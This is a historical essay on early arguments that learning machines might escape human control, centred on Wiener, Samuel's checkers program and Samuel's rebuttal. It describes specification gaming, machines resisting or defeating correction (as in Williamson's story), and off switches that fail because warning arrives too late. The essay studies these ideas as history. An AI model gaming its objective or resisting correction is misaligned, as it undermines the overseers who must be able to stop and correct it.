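# Early Warnings that Thinking Machines Might Escape Human Control, from the Golem Comparison of the 1960s to Today's AI

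## What was a "thinking machine" in 1960, and who had already worried about one?

In the 1960s and 1970s, a few mathematicians, computer scientists, scholars and popular writers argued that machines able to learn, or to out-think people, might escape human control. The best known was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener and Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, both compared the computer to the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. I. J. Good, a British statistician, asked whether a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would stay docile. Many of their colleagues thought the worry was misplaced. Much of what they argued about is now a subject of research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

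Machines in 1960 were modest, and "thinking machine" was a loose phrase. Some of the more exact vocabulary came from Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A central idea in that study is feedback, which means using information about the results so far to correct the next action. A thermostat works by feedback, and so does a person standing upright. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they receive no signal about the position of their limbs.

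A learning machine uses feedback on its own conduct to change how it chooses actions, so that it does better by a given measure of success. The simplest game-playing programs did not learn. They gave fixed values to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, picked the move with the highest total, and played the same way in every game. A learning program revises those values with experience, so a trick that once beat it may stop working.

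### Samuel's checkers program

The learning machine Wiener had in mind played checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had worked on it for years in his spare time. A version that learned was running in 1955, and he showed it on television in February 1956. In 1959 he published a full account of how it worked, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

Checkers suited the purpose because it has simple rules and a definite goal, yet no computer could play it by working through every possible line of play. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A machine that made three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries to finish.

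The program looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, usually to a depth of at least three moves. If a capture was pending, it searched further, because counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading. It always stopped at twenty moves because it ran out of memory.

At the end of each line of play, the program had to judge a board on which nobody had yet won. It used a weighted sum, multiplying a number for each feature of the board by a weight for that feature's importance and adding up the results. The score always included the count of pieces, along with sixteen features at a time from a list of thirty-eight that Samuel had supplied. One counted the squares to which a side could move, and another counted the men on the eight central squares. Some had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and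 Samuel had found them more or less by accident.

The program then worked backwards from the scored boards to choose its next move. At each of its own turns it selected the move that was best for itself, and at each of the opponent's turns the reply that was worst for itself. It could not simply aim for the highest-scoring board, because getting there would require the opponent's cooperation.

In an example with invented numbers, the sides are level in pieces and only two features count: centre (the program's men on the central squares minus the opponent's) and mobility (the program's available moves minus the opponent's). Centre has a weight of 3 and mobility a weight of 1. The program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

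| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Centre | Mobility | Score with weights 3 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | +2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| A | second | −1 | +4 | 1 | 6 |
| B | first | +1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | second | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

With weights of 3 and 1, the best of the four boards is worth 5. Move A could lead to it, but a sensible opponent would choose the reply that leaves a board worth only 1. Move B guarantees at least 2, so the program plays B and estimates the value of the current position as 2.

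Samuel found a clever way for the program to learn. It had no teacher to tell it whether a score was right, and it could check its scores only with the formula that Samuel wanted it to improve. But he noticed that a score reached by searching ahead is more reliable than one calculated without searching, even when both come from the same formula. The program could therefore use the first kind of score to correct the second.

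In the invented example, suppose the board on the program's previous turn had a centre of −1 and a mobility of +2. Without looking ahead, the program scored it 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The search now gives 2, so the earlier score was 3 points too low. The program should therefore give more weight to mobility, which raised the score, and less to centre, which lowered it. If both weights move to 2, the old board scores 2 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 2, which matches the search. The last column of the table shows how the new weights affect play. Move A now guarantees a score of 2 and move B only 0, so the program would switch from B to A on the same board, although no programmer had told it to prefer A.

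The real program adjusted its weights more gradually. It tracked how well the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of the error, and set the weights accordingly. It also replaced features that kept proving useless with others from the reserve. For practice it played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta's stayed fixed for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost a few times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula to get it out of a dead end.

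Its progress was fast and rather erratic. Samuel called its play in the first seven games of one series of twenty-eight "extremely poor". By the third set of seven games, fairly good amateurs were calling the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". In a second series, after Samuel had made the learning procedure more stable, Alpha won eighteen of the first twenty-eight games, lost four and drew six. After thirteen or fourteen games of that series, the program had detected that many features had started with the wrong sign, which meant it had been treating advantages as drawbacks or the reverse.

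Samuel wrote in his abstract that a computer can learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, and that this takes 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Wiener, lecturing in December 1959, a few months after the paper came out, gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours. Samuel's games averaged 68 moves, and he usually held the machine to about thirty seconds a move, so a series of twenty-eight games would have taken roughly sixteen hours, which is within Wiener's range. Samuel is the better authority on his own program, but the gap matters little, because if Wiener was wrong, he overstated how long the machine took to learn.

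After twenty-eight games, though, the version of Samuel's program that adjusted its weights still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Years later, a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the program played much better but still could not outplay the masters. Wiener was impressed by the narrower fact that a machine had overtaken its own programmer.

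In the 1959 paper, Samuel's program set its own weights for nearly everything, but he fixed the sign of the piece count by hand because it determined which game the program learned to play. Had he reversed the sign, the program would have learned "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept improving at it with practice. This bears more directly on the question of control than the program's playing strength does, because the learning procedure improves play towards whatever goal the programmer has entered and contains no check on whether that goal is the intended one.

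Samuel's program, which ran on an IBM 704, learned by adjusting its quick score for a position to match the score it got by searching ahead. In a footnote, Samuel noted that it could in principle make the two scores match perfectly without learning any checkers. It might, for instance, score every position by the number of squares on the board, which never changes. He prevented this by requiring the scoring formula to include the piece count. AI researchers now call this kind of failure specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success while missing its purpose.

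### Warnings before 1960

People feared being overtaken by machines long before any machine could learn. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The English writer Samuel Butler had signed it "Cellarius". In it he applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to levers, clocks and steam engines.

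Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. People kept and improved the useful ones, and were steadily giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. In his view, people were building their own successors. He expected machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Humanity might even be better off in its "state of domestication". Butler still called for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers found that impossible, he added, the damage was already done, and people were not just enslaved but "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

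It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler's letter. It looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines", which is at least partly a joke, and two years later he tried out a quite different idea, that machines are extensions of the human body. He returned to the subject at length in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). But his argument about dependence does not rely on the joke, or on machines being intelligent. He saw more people tending machines every day and nobody in a position to stop. Wiener cited Butler in 1960 and complained that the public had dismissed his prediction too easily.

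The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the fear its most famous form in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1920), a play about a factory that makes artificial workers. The play brought the word "robot" into English. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and Blackbird (2022), an online literary journal, credits Čapek's brother Josef with suggesting it. The factory makes its robots of flesh and blood from synthetic organic matter, not metal, and they can suffer. *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, recounts how the human birth rate collapses while the robots come to see that their owners are exploiting them. The robots form unions, then rise up and kill humankind.

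After the premiere Čapek told a London weekly that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, in The MIT Press Reader, reprints part of the interview, in which he also distinguished between the old inventor Rossum, who wants to make an artificial man to prove God unnecessary, and the young Rossum, who only wants to manufacture. Čapek later called the robot a "Golem in modern form", according to *robots and golems oh my*, an exhibit at the Czech Center. The play is weak as a forecast about computers, because its robots rebel for the reasons exploited people do, and Samuel's program could not resent anything. But it gave many later readers the picture of revolt they had in mind when a scientist spoke of machines out of control.

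John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the modern computer, moved the subject from satire and theatre to mathematics. He wanted to know whether a machine can build another machine at least as complicated as itself, and he was not issuing a warning. Living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long ages of evolution their complexity has grown. Yet common sense suggests that a machine cannot do the same, because the builder must contain a full description of the product, plus the equipment to carry the description out, and so ought to be more complicated than the product.

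In a lecture of September 1948, von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, showed how to get round the difficulty. His design has three parts:

- a builder, which constructs whatever object an instruction describes;
- a copier, which duplicates instructions;
- a controller, which has the builder make the object, has the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate inside the new object and sets it loose.

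When this assembly receives an instruction that describes the assembly itself, it makes a working copy of itself, including the instruction. If the instruction also describes another machine, the assembly builds that machine too. A chance change in the added description alters the other machine without stopping the assembly's reproduction, much as a harmless mutation does in a living cell.

Von Neumann concluded that machines can only make things simpler than themselves until they reach a certain level of complication, above which they can make their equals or betters. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts, and said that above it the building of machines by machines "can become explosive", with each generation producing others more capable than itself.

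Von Neumann admitted in the same lecture that he had no proper definition of "complication", and that his claim would remain vague until someone supplied one. He did not have danger in mind, either. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, that he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard practical problems. But his result undermines the common, reassuring belief that a made thing must always be less than its maker. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists it as a forerunner of the "intelligence explosion" that Good later described. The two differ, though, because machines in von Neumann's scheme improve through alterations to the instruction, which does not require a machine that understands how to design a better one.

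In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s had laid the theoretical foundation for the computer, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. Once machine thinking had started, Turing thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control". Unlike Butler's letter, this was a plain expectation from someone who had worked on computers, and it rested on the idea that machines would learn from experience. Samuel's program did this on a small scale four years later. The prediction is much vaguer than its wording suggests, because taking control might mean a revolt like Čapek's, a drift into dependence like Butler's, or something else.

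### Three ways to lose control

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop what machines do. The early writers describe at least three ways this could happen, and they often switch from one to another without saying so.

One is literal obedience, where the machine does what it was told rather than what its owners wanted. Samuel's program with the sign reversed would be a harmless example. Wiener described a more damaging one, in which a bottle factory's program maximises output and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life.

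Another route is resistance, where the machine outwits its operators or fights them. In *R.U.R.* the resistance is violent. Wiener had a quieter form in mind when he compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have ended up managing a duller master. The routes can also combine. Williamson's machines take their orders literally, and they defeat anyone who tries to correct them by lobotomising people who object to their care.

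The last is surrender, in which people voluntarily hand decisions over to machines. Butler's letter warned of this, and a century later the writer Maxwell Cade, quoted by Muehlhauser, described a political reason for it. A government that built a superhuman machine would want good advice from it, and so would have to give it access to everything. Rival governments would then have to do the same or be dominated by those that had. Each government would act for reasons that seemed sound at the time, so the machine would not need to deceive or overpower anyone.

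An objection that answers one of these three worries may not answer the others. A machine with no desires of its own will not rebel as Čapek's robots do, but it can still make far more bottles than its owner wants. An off switch would save the bottle factory if someone noticed the problem in time, but it would not help people who rely on the machine so heavily that they dare not turn it off.

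## Why did Norbert Wiener think learning machines could escape control?

Ten years before he lectured on Samuel's program, Wiener thought the main danger lay with the people who owned the machines. He had come to automatic control during the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a radar-guided system for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The system never saw combat, his biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman recount in *Reintroducing Wiener* (Technology and Society). After the atomic bombs were dropped, he refused to let the military use any more of his work and began writing for the public about what the new machines would do to society.

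In 1949 The New York Times asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. He wrote two drafts, which the editors wanted to merge, but he was travelling in Mexico and gave up on the project. A scholar found the second draft in the MIT archives in 2012, and Markoff (2013) published excerpts in the same newspaper. The draft, Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949), is largely about work. Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees, and "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if owners kept valuing people as they did then. The draft also contains an early version of his later argument. Wiener wrote that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to have asked, and that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Markoff, 2013).

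He gave that defiance much less weight in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in Le Monde and imagined a governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) that would gather figures on production, markets and public opinion and work out a state's best move. Wiener feared that a group of people would use such a machine to tighten their hold on everyone else, or that politicians would govern by methods as narrow as a machine's. He did not expect the machine itself to seize power, because it was "far too crude and imperfect", and he wrote that the danger came "from what man makes of it". He also advised readers not to take Samuel Butler's vision of conquering machines too seriously.

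By the end of the 1950s, Wiener had changed his mind about Butler. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Near the start of the lecture, which *Science* printed on 6 May 1960, he complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger. He never explained why he changed his mind, but Samuel's program is the most likely cause. In the 1954 edition he had called the technique of building learning machines "still very imperfect". In the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948), he wrote that legends had long imagined powerful non-human agents, and that the only new thing was "that now we possess effective devices of this kind".

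### What the designer does not foresee

In his lecture, Wiener argued against a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers can step in and change its course at any time. Samuel soon defended the belief in reply, as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts.

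In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener accepted part of this belief. He agreed that, in a sense, the designer and the programmer had built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But this does not mean they foresaw the habits it would acquire. If Samuel had foreseen them all, he should have beaten his own program easily, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently.

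Wiener acknowledged that this proved little on its own, since Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again after some more instruction and practice. His claim in the lecture that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers is also weaker than it sounds. Samuel could still end a game, change the weights by hand or switch off the computer. He could no longer predict what the program would do, but people accept this whenever they employ someone who is better at a job than they are.

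Wiener showed that a maker can lose a contest to the thing he made. He also put the question in religious terms. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a game against God, who created him. The game is a sham if God is omnipotent, but a limited creator, such as an engineer, can lose. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the blogger aelkus reduces the argument to three conditions, none of which requires the player to have a mind: someone can list the legal moves, an unambiguous score ranks them, and the player can adjust its play to raise the score.

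### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener granted that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he warned that the understanding may come too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and criticism after that is no protection. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener said this can happen "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", because a machine that carries out a poor plan very quickly is still dangerous.

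Wiener thought the trouble came from the mismatch in pace, whichever partner was faster. At the end of the lecture he reversed the comparison, with the individual scientist as the fast partner in a slow process. He said that fifty years in the history of science are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who believes that research serves human ends can therefore only partly check that belief, and has to keep re-examining it. Wiener accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that it justified using every new power as fast as possible.

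Learning widens the gap, because the machine takes over part of the design work from the programmer. Wiener described a series of levels. Machines with fixed weights are at the lowest, and learning machines like Samuel's are one level up. At a higher level still, a machine might decide how much of the record of past games is still relevant, as a chess theorist does when he sees that a fashionable opening is outdated. Wiener knew of no definite limit to these levels. He thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, but that this level would keep moving upwards.

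Wiener argued that with automatic programming, the designer and the operator no longer effectively understand many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He did not expect engineers to hold back for that reason. In 1961 he reported that an MIT laboratory had found it very difficult to program even a rigid machine by hand, and saw "an urgent need for devices to program this programming".

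In 1959 the loss of understanding was small. Samuel could inspect every part of his program, including its weights, though he might have had trouble explaining why a particular set of weights won games. Wiener was projecting from this mild case to machines that nobody had yet built, and his conclusion depended on learning programs becoming much larger and faster than Samuel's.

### Why an off switch may not help

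In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener questioned a claim he had heard "again and again", that learning machines could not be a new danger because people can always turn them off. He argued that people can't use the switch effectively unless they know the danger point has arrived, and that they don't necessarily know this just because they built the machine.

This was why he had brought up the patients with ataxia, who fall although their muscles work. Similarly, a person with a finger on an off switch is able to press it, but the signal to do so may not arrive in time.

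Wiener's bottle factory shows how a good switch can fail. He gave no figures, so these are invented. A bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 15, and customers buy a million a month. The owner has $300,000 in the bank and installs a control program that maximises output. The factory makes a million bottles in the first month, and after that the program finds ways to add half a million to each month's production.

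| Month | Bottles made (millions) | Unsold stock (millions) | Profit or loss for the month | Money in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | +$50,000 | $350,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $350,000 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −$50,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | −$150,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7.5 | −$200,000 | −$150,000 |

Suppose the accounts take three months to reach the owner. At the end of month 5, the latest figures are for month 2, when production was up by half and there was $350,000 in the bank. The owner first sees a loss at the end of month 6. By then, although the switch has worked the whole time, the owner is $150,000 in debt and has enough bottles in the warehouse for seven and a half months of sales.

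If the accounts take only one month, the owner sees the first loss at the end of month 4, with $200,000 left. The owner can then easily stop the line and sell from stock for three months. The program, its goal and the switch are the same in both cases, and only the delay differs. With a faster machine, a shorter delay would be enough to ruin the owner.

### Getting what one asked for

The factory's other fault was its goal, because the owner wanted money but asked for bottles. Wiener thought folk tales had explored this kind of mistake better than any engineer. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the words that stop it. When he breaks it in two, both halves keep fetching water. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned before he found the right charm, even if he had known it was somewhere in his master's books.

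In W. W. Jacobs's grimmer story *The Monkey's Paw*, a dried paw grants a man three wishes, and he asks for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the family £200. The father then wishes his son back, hears a ghost knocking at the door, and uses the last wish to send it away. His first wish was granted exactly as he worded it, but he had not said that his son should live.

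Wiener concluded from the tales that people should expect a bad result whenever two agents "essentially foreign to each other" work together and one has not fully conveyed the purpose to the other. His article is now best known for its warning that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really desire, and not merely "a colorful imitation of it".

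*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the sentence as an early statement of the problem of making AI act in keeping with human values. The quotation omits a clause in which Wiener explained that people might be unable to interfere because the action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to step in before it is over. That clause makes the warning conditional, since a badly stated purpose need not be fatal where people can see what is happening and correct it as they go. Wiener later wrote that people normally get what they want this way, by comparing each intermediate result with what they had expected and turning back if it looks wrong. If the whole process runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, the outcome depends on how well people stated the goal at the beginning.

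Wiener's view of learning machines had also shifted. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he used "completely literal-minded" only for decision-making machines that cannot learn, and compared them to the monkey's paw. He compared a machine that learns to the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, which has sworn to kill whoever lets it out of its bottle. Such a machine need not decide as people would wish. By 1961 he was calling learning machines literal-minded as well. Samuel's program fits both descriptions, because its way of playing changed without anyone directing the changes, while its goal stayed as Samuel had entered it.

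Wiener worried most about the use of learning machines in nuclear war. He thought it "quite in the cards" that they would help decide when to launch the weapons. But a learning machine needs experience, and any nuclear war long enough to provide it would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to train on war games instead, where the rules define victory.

In another example with invented numbers, the machine gains one point for each enemy base destroyed and loses one for each of its own side's bases lost. Cities do not affect the score. The machine's side has 100 cities, and the machine can choose from three policies.

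| Policy | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Own cities lost | Score under the rules | Score if a lost city costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out strike | 90 | 40 | 95 | 50 | −45 |
| Limited strike | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| No strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that maximises the score under these rules will learn to launch an all-out strike, which wins by 50 points and leaves five cities standing. Wiener called this kind of result "a nominal victory on points". If the planners subtract a point for each lost city, the best policy is not to strike.

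Counting lost cities in the score is not enough to rule out the all-out strike. If each lost city subtracts only half a point, the strike scores 50 − 47.5 = 2.5 and is still the best choice. If the planners subtract a full point per city but their model of the war wrongly predicts only 20 lost cities, the strike scores 30 and wins again. Wiener had reason to expect such forecasting errors, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, and the damage could only be guessed. In 1964 he complained that those who guessed the least damage could pass themselves off as the patriots. He had no direct evidence that either superpower was training machines in this way, and wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that one or both were considering it.

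### The clever slave

Wiener made another argument in the lecture, which he presented as a moral problem. He said that slavery is both cruel and self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to really help but also subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he said. He expected the dominance that Butler foresaw to come nearer as machines came to work at a higher "psychological level".

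The comparison with a slave is the weakest part of Wiener's case. A slave has a life of his own and good reason to resent his owner, and Wiener did not say what would correspond to that in a machine. Another reading fits the rest of the lecture better. A master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning has to take the slave's advice on trust, and is soon approving decisions the slave has made. This can happen without any resentment, simply because the slave understands more than the master does. But Wiener gave only the example of the Greek philosopher and his dull Roman owner, and did not explain how the slave came to dominate.

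It is also the only one of his arguments that needs a highly intelligent machine. The sorcerer's broom has no intelligence, and the bottle factory, which needs speed and a wrong goal, would go bankrupt even if its program had never learned anything. Learning matters because it hides the machine's methods from its designer, as even a checkers program showed.

Wiener did not rate the machines of his day very highly. He told his audience in Chicago that the brain was far more effective than an intelligent machine in the higher areas of logic. In 1964 he estimated that a computer with powers comparable to the brain's would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper, and he thought existing computers were almost helpless with the vague, half-formed ideas that people handle in poems and novels. Of his arguments, only the one about slaves depended on machines becoming as intelligent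 as people.

### Fail-safe devices and gadget worshipers

*God and Golem, Inc.* is a short book based on lectures Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar near Paris that summer. Its title compares the machine to the Golem of Prague. Much of the book concerns religion and machines that copy themselves, but it also discusses fail-safe devices, a then-fashionable safety measure designed to make machines fail harmlessly. A failing pump, for example, should empty itself of water rather than explode.

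Wiener thought fail-safe devices were legitimate and useful against dangers that people understand, but worth very little against dangers nobody has recognised, because engineers must know which failures are harmful to steer away from them. He wrote that remote dangers to the whole human race "do not bear a label on their face". His examples suggest another problem. In the war game, the machine works perfectly throughout, so a device that responds only to malfunctions would never activate.

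He also explained that careless, incomplete goals had done little harm in the past because people lacked the means to achieve much of what they wanted. At a dinner, he and a group of doctors discussed whether medicine might one day cure old age, and he found the idea terrifying. Fighting death is a good aim while doctors usually fail, he argued, but if they always succeeded, humanity could not long survive the indefinite prolongation of all lives, and doctors would have to decide whose to end. The aim had always been incomplete, but nobody had noticed because medicine was too weak to achieve it. He expected automation to make other incomplete goals dangerous in the same way, by giving people the means to achieve them.

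The book returns to the people in charge, who had worried Wiener in 1950. He used the term "gadget worshipers" for engineers and organisers who admire machines for being free of human limitations. They like subordinates who never talk back. They can also avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that they do not fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity". Wiener thought this was an old habit. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and an officer mixes blank cartridges with live ones so that no member of a firing squad can be certain of having killed. He predicted that the official who starts the next atomic war will soothe his conscience in the same way.

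This motive could keep someone from using an off switch. The bottle manufacturer would have stopped the line if the news had reached him in time, but a gadget worshiper may prefer not to hear the news, because anyone who knows and does nothing is to blame. Faster reports would not solve that problem. Wiener admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any particular case, and he offered no study of how officials behave around machines.

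### Handles, critics and revision

Wiener wanted people to be able to take control of automatic machines, not to stop building them. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control" if he found himself heading for a tree. A handle suits a car because the passenger can see the tree. By Wiener's own argument, it would do less for the bottle manufacturer, who could take over but could not see the danger coming.

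In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had earlier suggested keeping some things fixed as a machine learns. He distinguished preferences, which experience may change, from constraints, which it may not. If the rules of chess are only preferences, a learning machine might turn without notice into one that does something else. Building them in as constraints lets the machine improve its tactics without changing the rules. This works for limits that someone can write down exactly, such as the rules of chess.

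Wiener proposed a human critic for goals that nobody can write down. His main example was machine translation, which a program can learn only if it gets feedback on which translations are good. He considered an automatic test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates it back. The result has to be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient; two machines that left every word unchanged would also pass it.

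Wiener did not believe that linguistics could supply a complete set of rules for good translation, then or in the foreseeable future. So he proposed that an expert translator teach the machine "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils", much as companies now train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. While translating, the machine could offer many grammatical versions of each sentence, and the expert would choose the one that best fitted the sense. After enough teaching, the machine might manage alone, apart from an occasional refresher course. A translation office would still employ a trusted linguist, who could do considerably more work than before.

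The same applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine might pick out signs for the doctor to consider, but Wiener saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis. He expected a machine that followed a closed, permanent policy to cause "much ill health and many deaths" sooner or later.

The word "permanent" mattered to him as much as "closed". Even a well-chosen goal goes out of date, so people have to revise it as conditions change. He thought the rules of economics changed every ten years or so. In politics, he thought both sides of the Cold War were trying to make the ideas of a long-past period permanent, Marx's on one side and Adam Smith's on the other. He had made this argument in a Moscow philosophy journal in 1961, and the editors printed a much longer article beside his, setting out his errors from a Marxist standpoint. He had no doubt that an American journal would have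 produced a similar reaction from the other side.

One reader, aelkus, objects that Wiener gave no instructions as simple and powerful as his diagnosis, and that his fables show the problem from the designer's point of view rather than that of the people who have to live with the machine. The first objection is fair, because a handle, a critic and a regular review all depend on someone having the time and information to judge what the machine is doing, and Wiener had spent most of the lecture explaining why they might have neither. A critic also slows the machine to human reading speed, which removes part of the reason for using it.

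The other complaint applies better to Wiener's later writings than to his earlier ones. In 1950 his warning was mainly about people who use machines to control other people, and they became secondary only when he shifted his focus to learning machines. Wiener also knew the limits of relying on a human critic to judge a machine's output. Translators can recognise a good translation and doctors a sound diagnosis, but "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts".

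## Why did Arthur Samuel and other computer scientists disagree?

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after the journal printed Wiener's lecture. Wiener had used the checkers program, which Samuel wrote, as evidence that machines were beginning to escape their makers' control. Samuel called his reply a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of the reply, with some cuts.

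Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it does not work by magic, that it has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink quotes a fuller version of that sentence, which includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Wiener had attributed this belief to the man in the street, but Samuel, who knew more about learning programs than almost anyone, shared it.

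### The case against a machine with a will

A computer applies a program to data, and the two together determine the result. Samuel argued that any intention a machine seems to have is either the programmer's own or a "subsidiary" one derived from it by the programmer's rules. In his checkers program, the aim of winning came from Samuel. A preference for holding the central squares would be subsidiary, because the program would adopt it only if his learning procedure showed that it helped.

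Wiener had described machines that learn at higher and higher levels, and Samuel accepted that they were coming. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modify them. He also expected programs to instruct one machine in how to design and build a more powerful one. But he thought no machine could do any of this until somebody had shown it how. However long the chain of programs writing programs became, he thought the intention would still come from the person at the start of it.

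Samuel's 1959 paper contains good evidence for this view. One version of his program learned by rote, storing positions with their scores and looking them up in later games. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so once the program had stored enough of these endings, every move it considered led to a win, and it had no reason to choose the move that would finish the game. Samuel had to supply what he called a sense of direction, which a player that wanted to win would not have needed. He made the program lower a position's score slightly for each move it lay in the future, so that the program would take a quick win when ahead and play for time when behind.

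Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently expected readers to reject both. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, held something close to the second view. According to Burck, they argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes supply the first program and life supplies the inputs. If they were right, people have intentions even though those intentions also come from what has gone into them. Samuel's argument therefore needed some further difference between people and machines, which he took for granted.

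### What "put in" can mean

The claim that machines do only what people program them to do is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise.

The claim is true in one sense, because a computer running the same program on the same data, including any random numbers, will give the same output. But this offers little comfort, because the rules of checkers also determine which games are possible and fit on a page, yet whoever wrote them surely didn't foresee all those games. The claim is reassuring only if it means that a machine can produce nothing beyond what people know and intend.

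Samuel's program is a counterexample to that stronger claim. He gave it a list of features whose correct signs and weights were, in his abstract's words, "unknown and unspecified", and it corrected many signs that he had set wrongly. His paper also mentions a programming error that, for part of the second series of games, disabled the step in which one of the program's two players took over the other's winning weights. The machine had correctly carried out the program Samuel gave it, but that program contained a mistake he had not intended.

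*How to build a game-learning machine* (Gardner, 1962), a column in Scientific American, describes a device that lets anyone test the claim at home. The device is a set of 24 matchboxes that plays hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a board of nine squares. Each box shows a position that the machine may face and holds one coloured bead for each legal move. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, draws a bead without looking and makes the move that its colour stands for. After each game the operator puts the beads back, but if the machine lost, the operator removes the bead for its last move for good. If the machine reaches a position whose box is empty, it resigns and loses the bead for its previous move.

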